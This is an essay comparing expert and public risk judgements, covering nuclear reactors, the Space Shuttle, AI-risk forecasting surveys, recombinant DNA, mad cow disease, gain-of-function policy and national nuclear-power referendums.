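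Parties sometimes give their supporters no advice on how to vote. In 2022, Californians voted on two rival plans to legalise sports betting. The Democratic Party opposed Proposition 27 but took no position on Proposition 26. Petitpas and Sciarini, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns*, asked party supporters for their views on the main arguments and how they were voting. About 60 per cent voted in line with their own views of the arguments on Proposition 27, compared with 38 per cent on Proposition 26. The plans differed in other ways, so the lack of advice may not explain the whole gap. Swiss parties campaign much harder than Californian ones. By the end of a 2023 Swiss campaign on a climate law, about 80 per cent of party supporters knew their party's position, whereas most supporters in California still could not say what theirs was the day before the vote.

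### Reactors and rockets

Specialists who have studied a technology for years should judge its dangers better than voters who adopt a lobby group's view. Researchers can compare specialists' estimates for reactors and rockets with later accidents.

In 1975, the US government published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Too few meltdowns had occurred to estimate their frequency directly, so his team broke accidents down into steps. An event tree sets out what could follow a burst pipe, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree traces the failure of each system back to pumps, valves and operators, whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100. That path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. The multiplication assumes that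 the failures are independent, which is false if the same fire can burst the pipe and disable the pumps. Adding up all the paths, the team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Rasmussen's team had expected this kind of accident, having identified small leaks and human error as major dangers.

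By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so. At Rasmussen's estimate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, about 0.7 meltdowns would have been expected. There had been three major accidents with meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more at that rate was only about 4 per cent. Counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately makes five meltdowns and reduces the chance to about 1 in 1,000, but those three were not independent, because a single tsunami caused them all. The worldwide rate was four to seven times Rasmussen's estimate, depending on the count.

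This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, whose team studied two American reactors and no Soviet ones. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one such accident. At his estimated rate, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years is about 18 per cent, so the American record is compatible with his figure, but also with a risk several times higher.

NASA's managers greatly underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, found that managers put the chance at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, killing its crew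 of seven. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Over the whole programme, it lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

The managers could have seen the danger by counting past failures. A safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might reduce the failure rate, but only to about 1 in 100.

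The managers had taken comfort from 24 successful flights, but these were weak evidence. A run of 24 successes would happen about 79 per cent of the time if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and almost always if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The successes favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. After the accident on the next flight, the evidence favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. Hot gas had also damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers had treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

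The managers and engineers worked on the same programme and both could claim to be experts, so a rule that left the decision to experts would not have settled which group's figure to use.

Engineers can be overconfident too. In 1976, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke reported asking seven internationally known specialists how high an earth embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each specialist also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the specialists had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1 per cent. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) discusses the biases of experts alongside those of lay people.

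### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters have no past cases of human extinction to learn from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on this risk, held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods.

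In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

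Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a poor score. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts could also have an innocent explanation, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable should give low figures for the near future and high ones for later.

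The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates for AI are out of date. Its short-range questions are more useful because some of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives scores for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred on four AI tests, while specialists gave 24.6 per cent. For one of these results, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

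Specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. They were closer to the truth on AI but further from it on green technology. For example, they expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. People who work in a field may simply expect more from it, so the specialists' better forecasts of AI progress may not be a reason to trust their higher estimates of the danger from AI.

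Educated members of the public also answered some of the questions and did far worse, scoring about as far below the typical participant as someone at the 3rd percentile is below the median. This is direct evidence against asking untrained voters for technical forecasts. The specialists' performance was less impressive than this comparison suggests, though, because individual forecasters could not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Combining the forecasts helped considerably, as one would expect from the jury theorem when errors differ.

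The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose views about extinction deserved more weight. So far this has not worked, because the most and least accurate participants were equally worried about the long run.

### Specialists and the public on AI

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

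The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, and 21 per cent for people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both averages fell to about 12 per cent. The average for companies and countries racing each other fell from about 17 to 7 per cent, but no risk's average fell below 5 per cent.

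The study defined "catastrophic" broadly, as more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025, not all of it involving AI. Five years of losses at that rate would pass the financial threshold even if nobody died. The 18 risks in the study overlap and would tend to happen together, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

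They also acknowledge that their participants had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each person rated only the risks they knew best, which may have raised the figures further. Debate did not remove the disagreement. Participants differed most over how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for dangers with no historical precedent.

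A survey with a narrower definition produced much smaller numbers. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. The corresponding estimates for the chance by 2100 were 2 and 10 per cent. Anyone who quotes an expert estimate of "catastrophic risk from AI" therefore needs to say how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

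The same survey asked experts, superforecasters and the public for the chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62 per cent and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, but the public's figure was 35 per cent. The public was less alarmed than the experts about AI, whereas most of the lay groups in the 1970s had been far more alarmed than the specialists about nuclear power. The public's lower estimate does not mean it is more willing to accept the risk.

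Other members of the public give very different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a report on a 2023 survey, found that the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question before it started, gave a median answer in the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the researchers did. Their answers are weak evidence of what the general public thinks, but they show how easily a campaigner on either side could find a group that agrees with them and present it as the public.

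### Scoring forecasts of unprecedented events

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and rarer events require more of them. Suppose she makes 100 independent forecasts of 1 per cent each, but the true chance is 3 per cent for each event. There is about a one-in-five chance that at most one of the events will happen, and she will then look well calibrated even though she has understated the danger threefold.

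A short safety record cannot show that a severe accident is very unlikely. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly risk is below *p*, regulators need about 3/*p* independent years without an accident. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, that is 3,000 years. The world's 400 or so reactors accumulate that much experience in less than eight years, so regulators can learn something from their record. A danger that threatens the whole world at once provides only one year of experience per year, so collecting the same evidence would take 3,000 years.

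Even waiting until 2100 would hardly show whose extinction forecasts were better. Nobody would be left to score them if humanity died out, and its survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI over the specialists' 3 per cent by only about 1.03 to 1.

Some parts of an estimate of catastrophic risk can be tested. Engineers can check the failure rates of valves and count near misses. If an expert says that a laboratory accident would infect ten workers before anyone noticed, a smaller accident can prove the expert wrong. Forecasters can also be scored on events that should come before a disaster, and the tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030. These tests can expose people who are overconfident or misunderstand how the technology works. They cannot show that anyone has thought of every way it might fail, and researchers have not yet found a link between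 accuracy on small questions and accuracy on the largest ones.

This limits what experts can claim under the proposal that they estimate a risk and citizens set the limit. If a citizens' panel had decided in 2022 to allow advanced AI only when the chance of extinction by 2100 was below 1 per cent, the median superforecaster's estimate would have been within that limit, but the median specialist's would not. The panel would have had to choose between them without a record showing which group was right.

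## What expert bodies decided and how their advice held up

Governments usually have to act on expert advice before anyone can tell whether it is right. Enough time has passed to compare the advice with at least some of what followed in the cases of recombinant DNA, mad cow disease, experiments on dangerous pathogens and Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

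In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a call for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might cause a disease nobody had seen before. Berg admitted that the pause would delay some worthwhile research and might end some of it. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can tell, scientists kept to the pause.

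At the three-day Asilomar conference the following February, participants agreed to match each laboratory's precautions to the estimated danger of the experiment, to develop safer bacteria for the work, and to keep postponing the most worrying experiments, such as those with DNA from pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, had already created a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. That summer, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to consider the same danger.

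The guidelines were strict at first and loosened as evidence came in. The bacterial strain most laboratories used turned out to survive poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists also tried to cause the feared accident on purpose. They put the DNA of a virus that gives mice tumours into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval in advance. By then the committee also included lawyers, ethicists and other outsiders.

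None of the feared epidemics from altered gut bacteria has happened. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says people who use insulin should be grateful for Asilomar, because engineered microbes now make the drug. This good outcome is weaker evidence that the conference worked than it seems, because if the bacteria were always harmless, a careless meeting would have had the same result. The better evidence is that biologists accepted a delay when colleagues asked for one, and that a committee withdrew rules it no longer needed.

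The narrow agenda drew criticism from the start. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the scientists had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means", which left out the purposes of the research and its possible abuses. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers present, recalled in a report by Michigan Public (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about doing the work. But they had only three days, and gene therapy was years away, so a wider agenda might have produced no rules at all. Still, the omission of biological weapons mattered, because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, which rules about laboratory precautions could not stop.

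The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried to correct this. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes more than 300 participants, over twice as many as in 1975, including regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger leaders. Biological weapons were on the agenda this time. Cohen (2025) reports in *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats* that, at the start, about 75 people stood around a pit on the beach and threw in sand to "bury" the original conference.

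In the harshest reassessment, *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the public may accept scientists governing themselves for a while, but that in the long run this has created distrust. His claim is hard to test, because trust in scientists has risen and fallen for many reasons since 1975. NIH has moved away from the original design. In August 2026, after six regional listening sessions, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards, genetically modified or not, and reduces the requirements for low-risk research.

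### Mad cow disease and the Southwood report

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, slowly destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in 1986, raising the worry that people could catch it by eating beef. In April 1988, the government asked Sir Richard Southwood, a zoologist at Oxford, to lead a working party on what the disease meant for animal and human health. His three colleagues were a virologist, a neurologist and a veterinary scientist. According to The Scientist, none of the four had active research experience of this family of diseases.

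The working party thought that BSE had come from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for two centuries without apparent harm, so the working party concluded in its February 1989 report that the risk to humans "appears remote". It also warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong. It advised makers of baby food to leave out offal from cattle and sheep but gave no such advice about food for adults, and critics soon asked why adults should eat offal that was unfit for babies.

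There was little direct evidence either way. Diseases of this kind can take ten years or more to produce symptoms, so the working party could infer almost nothing from the absence of human cases in 1989.

On the day the report was published, the government repeated its finding that the risk appeared remote, in a statement recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In the following years ministers and officials cited this provisional opinion as if it had shown that beef was safe. From November 1989 they banned cattle brain, spinal cord and some other offal from human food. But they presented the ban as an extra safeguard that the science did not strictly require, which gave slaughterhouses little reason to take it seriously.

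In May 1990, vets found a disease similar to BSE in a cat. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, so the discovery weakened the comparison the working party had relied on. According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, a later inquiry found that the chief veterinary officer should not have given his minister the impression that a link with BSE was unlikely. Also in May 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

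On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans. Doctors had found ten young people with a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which is always fatal. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The new variant has since killed 178 people in Britain, so the working party was wrong about the risk to humans. But the most pessimistic forecasts of the following decade were much too high. In 2000, epidemiologists thought the eventual toll might reach 136,000.

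Lord Phillips, a judge, led the BSE inquiry, which opened in March 1998 and published its 16 volumes in October 2000, well over a year late (Centre for Scientific Archives, 2024). The inquiry found that the government had not lied. The Independent quotes its view that "the vast majority" of those involved sincerely believed BSE was no threat to people. Their mistake was to worry more about public panic than about the chance that they were wrong. In a passage that a minister read to the House of Lords, the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 (Hansard, 2000).

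The inquiry also criticised how the government carried out its own precautions. In July 1988 the government had banned farmers from using cattle feed made from the remains of cattle and sheep, which spread the disease. But mills made pig and poultry feed on the same machines, and traces of it got into cattle feed. More than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE. Poor communication between departments caused further delay, according to an MP's summary of the findings in a 2001 debate (Hansard (2001)).

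According to a Health Foundation summary, Phillips recommended taking reasonable precautions even against unlikely risks, and telling the public about them. A government that follows this advice will sometimes pay for precautions against dangers that turn out not to exist. But banning offal from everyone's food in February 1989, nine months before Britain did, would have cost little compared with destroying millions of cattle after 1996.

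### American rules on making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the results were safe to publish. The board has up to 25 voting members, from microbiologists to police and intelligence specialists, but it only gives advice (NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*). It first recommended leaving out the methods, then changed its mind after reading revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

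The board had been asked about publication after the viruses already existed. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the government intervened earlier in the process by pausing funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals before paying for them. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process could be stronger.

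By January 2023, only three lines of research had gone through the extra review (WFDD, 2023). NIH took this as a sign that little research was risky enough to need it. It could also mean that officials were not sending risky proposals to the reviewers. Outsiders could not tell which was true, because the department did not say who the reviewers were or how they applied their criteria. In 2023, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), asked the department to publish more about both. It had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

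The board recommended wider rules in 2023. Some specialists told Zimmer and Mueller (2023) that the government should go further and create an independent agency, while others feared that vague wording would discourage useful, low-risk work. In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that were narrower than a proposal from the previous year (Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). Universities prepared to follow them from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 120 days and to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*).

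Officials missed that deadline by more than ten months. A geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or evades vaccines, if the result could do serious harm to society (United States Government, 2026). A single review body must check borderline proposals, name its members, declare that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report. These requirements answer some of the GAO's complaints, but the agencies that fund the research set up the body, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes recommendations.

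The policy also does not ban privately funded experiments or purely computational work, such as designing a new pathogen with software. Banning privately funded experiments would require further action by the government or Congress. The definition depends on what counts as serious harm to society, although the White House had promised that its order would discourage researchers from interpreting rules subjectively (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive.

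In November 2026, NIH was still holding back research it had flagged until it issued its own detailed rules (Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*). The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) counts 40 paused projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

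Nobody can yet say which side had the better risk estimate. The GAO interviewed eight specialists. Four thought research of this kind had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven knew of no outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, but the eighth thought it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt".

People also disagree about how well the government has learned from experience. Gillum and Vogel (2022) describe officials scrambling to respond to each alarming experiment without systematically learning from the last one. Carrie Wolinetz, a former head of science policy at NIH, told the Senate that each policy took years of consultation and that American oversight was arguably the most rigorous in the world (Wolinetz, 2024). Both accounts may be accurate, because the government could have consulted widely on each policy but started only after a scare.

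### Germany's Ethics Commission

In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. Days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, the government suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. Merkel appointed an Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply only after these decisions, and gave it about eight weeks to report.

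Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of the national research foundation, led the 17-member commission. Its members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the chairman of the chemical company BASF, a union leader, a philosopher and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Ortwin Renn was also a member. The US National Research Council had examined his model for combining interest groups, experts and citizens. None of the 17 members was a reactor engineer. A separate body, the Reactor Safety Commission, examined the plants and reported in May that they were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures, but that some were vulnerable to a crashing aircraft.

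The Ethics Commission judged whether the risk of nuclear power was acceptable, and acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risk more than the risk itself. Some members rejected nuclear power because the worst accident would be intolerable however unlikely it was, while others were willing to weigh reactors against the alternatives. Both groups could support closing the reactors within a decade because they thought Germany could replace them with less dangerous energy sources. Parliament approved the closures by 513 votes to 79 in June 2011. The last three reactors shut down in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies.

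The commission probably did not change the government's course. Its broad membership and a televised hearing may have helped the decision win such a large majority, but the accident and the anti-nuclear mood that followed would also explain the large majority.

The advice looks worse if one counts only deaths. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity in the first years, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Ten years of pollution at that rate would kill about 11,000 people. Worldwide, there has been about one major accident in every 4,800 reactor-years. At that rate, the eight reactors that closed in 2011 would have had about a 1.7 per cent chance of a major accident if they had run for another decade. Even if such an accident killed 100,000 people, the expected number of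 deaths would be about 1,700.

This comparison is rough, because German reactors were probably safer than the world average and coal burning fell later as renewable sources grew to supply about half of the country's electricity. It also leaves out the homes and land lost to evacuation. Commission members who thought a nuclear catastrophe intolerable would have rejected the calculation altogether. But they too had reason to ask what would replace the reactors in the first few years, and closing the coal plants first would have avoided many of the deaths.

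### Uncertainty, independence and review

It helps if experts publish their doubts, but ministers ignored those published in the Southwood report. The Asilomar rules dealt with doubt more practically by requiring biologists who could not rule out a danger to work in a more secure laboratory. The Southwood report set no such rule. It could have said, for instance, that a case in another species would be a reason to remove all risky offal from food, which would have made the 1990 case in a cat much harder to explain away.

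Southwood's working party reported to ministers who had a stake in the answer, since the Ministry of Agriculture was responsible for both the beef industry and the safety of beef. Britain separated these jobs in 2000 by creating the Food Standards Agency. NIH had a similar conflict of interest in the 1970s because it funded the research it regulated, yet its rules held up well. This may be partly because scientists argued about the rules in public, and because Congress and several cities were threatening stricter ones. Independence also helps little if a body starts work too late. Merkel's commission had members who did not depend on her, but the reactors were already shut down when it began.

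Later review seems to have mattered most to how well advice held up. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee kept meeting, looked at new experiments and changed its advice. Britain also had a standing committee on BSE from 1990, but its warnings competed with an official message that beef was safe, and changing that message would have embarrassed the people in charge of it. The American policy of 2026 requires a review at least every four years, which is slow for biology.

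A rule that starts out strict is also easier to review. NIH learned from experiments on mice that its rules were stricter than necessary, but the British government found out that its rules were too weak when ten people became sick. Strict rules also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and if one of the paused American projects would have led to a better treatment, nobody will know which patients it would have saved.

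## What national votes on nuclear power decided and what followed

Germany closed its reactors through a vote in parliament. Eight other electorates have voted on nuclear power directly, starting with Austria in 1978. Rehmet (2013), in *Direkte Demokratie und Atomenergie*, listed most of the votes up to 2013 for Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for referendums. By the end of November 2026 there had been 21, counting Italy's three linked questions of 1987 as one. Switzerland held nine of them. These are the other twelve:

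| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Ten years on, or by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start up the Zwentendorf reactor | 64% | 50.5% no | Reactor never started |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Choose one of three phase-out plans | 76% | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% | Twelve reactors running, six more than in 1980 |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three rules that helped the nuclear industry | 65% | 81% yes on the main rule | No reactors running |
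| Lithuania, October 2008 | Keep the Ignalina plant open until a new one is ready | 48% | Majority yes, but turnout too low | Ignalina closed in 2009 |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal plans for new reactors | 55% | 94% yes | No reactors running |
| Lithuania, October 2012 | Build a new plant | 53% | 65% no | No plant built |
| Bulgaria, January 2013 | Build a new plant | 20% | 61% yes, but turnout too low | No plant built |
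| Taiwan, November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power | 55% | 59% yes | Last reactor closed in 2025 |
| Taiwan, December 2021 | Start up the Lungmen plant | 41% | 53% no | Plant still idle |
| Kazakhstan, October 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 64% | 71% yes | Russian company chosen to lead the project |
| Taiwan, August 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant operating if the regulator finds it safe | 30% | 74% yes, but too few yes votes | Restart under review |
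| Taiwan, November 2026 | End the nuclear-free policy | 63% | 62% yes | Too early to tell |

### Austria's finished reactor

In the early 1970s, few Austrians objected to the reactor being built at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. More than half of the people in the region supported it and over 30 per cent were indifferent, according to Bayer in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*. Opposition spread after 1975. The government assumed that its critics lacked information, so in autumn 1976 it sent experts to speak around the country. Opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of reporters, and the campaign helped the opposition movement instead of calming it.

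Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for starting the reactor. The conservatives supported nuclear power in principle but said in 1978 that safety questions remained open. Kreisky had rejected a referendum but now accepted one, because otherwise his party would have had to start the reactor alone.

Polls predicted a clear yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, saying, "I do not want to say that I will definitely not resign." On 5 November 1978, 1,576,839 people voted to start the reactor and 1,606,308 voted against. The reactor would have opened if about 15,000 of those who voted no had voted yes.

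Kreisky's hint may have brought some of his own supporters to the polls, but it also gave conservatives a reason to vote no. hdgö's *1974–1978*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history, says that members of the People's Party became especially active against the reactor afterwards. Bayer puts more weight on the party's decision to tell its supporters to follow their consciences, since people who favoured nuclear power stayed at home in many of its strongholds. In Vorarlberg, the westernmost province, where people had already spent years fighting a planned reactor just across the Swiss border, 84 per cent voted no. The national margin was so small that any of these factors could have decided the result.

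Kreisky did not resign. In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned nuclear power. The following year his party won 51 per cent of the vote, its best result ever according to Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998).

The reactor's owners kept it in working order in case the country changed its mind. Opinion moved back in favour of nuclear power in the early 1980s, and in March 1985 the Social Democrats asked parliament to call a second referendum. One of their members argued that more than 350 nuclear plants were operating worldwide without a catastrophe. Parliament voted 91 to 90 in favour, but the motion failed because it needed a two-thirds majority. Thirteen months later a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Within days of learning how bad the accident was, leading politicians from both big parties gave up Zwentendorf for good.

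Austrians now tend to remember 1978 as the moment when the people rejected nuclear power. Bayer thinks this is largely a myth, and that party politics kept the reactor closed until Chernobyl made the decision easy. The country still needed electricity, and soon built a coal-fired power station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr.

### Sweden's three plans

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, Sweden's Social Democrats dropped their resistance to a referendum, and parliament set an advisory one for March 1980. Six Swedish reactors were running, and six more were either complete or under construction. The official report, Statistiska centralbyrån's *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), gives the text of the three plans on the ballot:

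- Line 1 would use up to twelve reactors and phase them out "at the rate which is possible" given the need for electricity.
- Line 2 had the same text on the front of the voting slip. The back added energy saving, public ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excess profits from hydroelectric power.
- Line 3 would close the six running reactors within ten years and never start the others.

No option in Sweden's 1980 referendum would have kept nuclear power permanently, but Lines 1 and 2 would both have doubled the number of reactors before phasing them out. The two lines differed mainly because of party politics. The conservative Moderates supported nuclear power but would not accept the public ownership proposed in Line 2, so they backed Line 1, while the Social Democrats and Liberals backed Line 2.

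In Sweden's 1980 referendum, Line 2 won 39.1 per cent of the vote, Line 3 won 38.7 per cent and Line 1 won 18.9 per cent. Line 2 led Line 3 by 22,433 votes, and seven times that many voters cast blank ballots. Supporters of nuclear power could correctly say that 58 per cent had voted for twelve reactors, because Lines 1 and 2 both allowed them. But all three lines proposed a phase-out, so opponents could also correctly say that nearly 97 per cent had voted for one.

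Sweden's parliament allowed all twelve reactors to operate but decided to close them by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. By 1985 all twelve were running. After Chernobyl, the government planned to close two of them in the mid-1990s, but it abandoned that plan in 1991. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline, and in 2010 it allowed new reactors to replace old ones. Since 2024 Swedish law has not limited the number of reactors. Sweden has never held a second referendum on nuclear power. Six of the twelve reactors have closed, several because they were losing money.

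The voting rules were more inclusive than usual, since 221,553 foreign citizens who had lived in Sweden for several years could vote. But Danes in Copenhagen, about 20 kilometres from the Barsebäck plant, had no vote, and their government spent years pressing Sweden to close the plant. Swedes who lived near Barsebäck were less worried. Its county, Malmöhus, gave Line 3 24.9 per cent, the lowest share in the country. Living near a reactor did not always have this effect, since support for Line 3 reached 42.8 per cent in Halland, home of the Ringhals plant.

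### Taiwan's four votes

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016, promising to end nuclear power by 2025, and wrote the deadline into law. In November 2018 voters voted to repeal it, and the government removed it from the law within days. But in January 2019 the economy minister said that no plant would get an extension or restart, citing practical obstacles and public opposition. The reactors kept closing as their 40-year licences expired. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports that the last one, Maanshan 2, left the grid on 17 May 2025. It had been supplying about 3 per cent of Taiwan's electricity.

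In 2018, Taiwan's voters opposed a fixed deadline for ending nuclear power, but in 2021 they rejected a proposal to start up Lungmen, a nearly finished plant that the government had mothballed.

Taiwan's August 2025 referendum on the Maanshan nuclear plant fell about 659,000 short of the 5 million yes votes it needed. With the same split of opinion, a turnout of about 34 per cent would have met the threshold, but actual turnout was just under 30 per cent. Opponents gained nothing by staying at home, because the threshold counts only yes votes.

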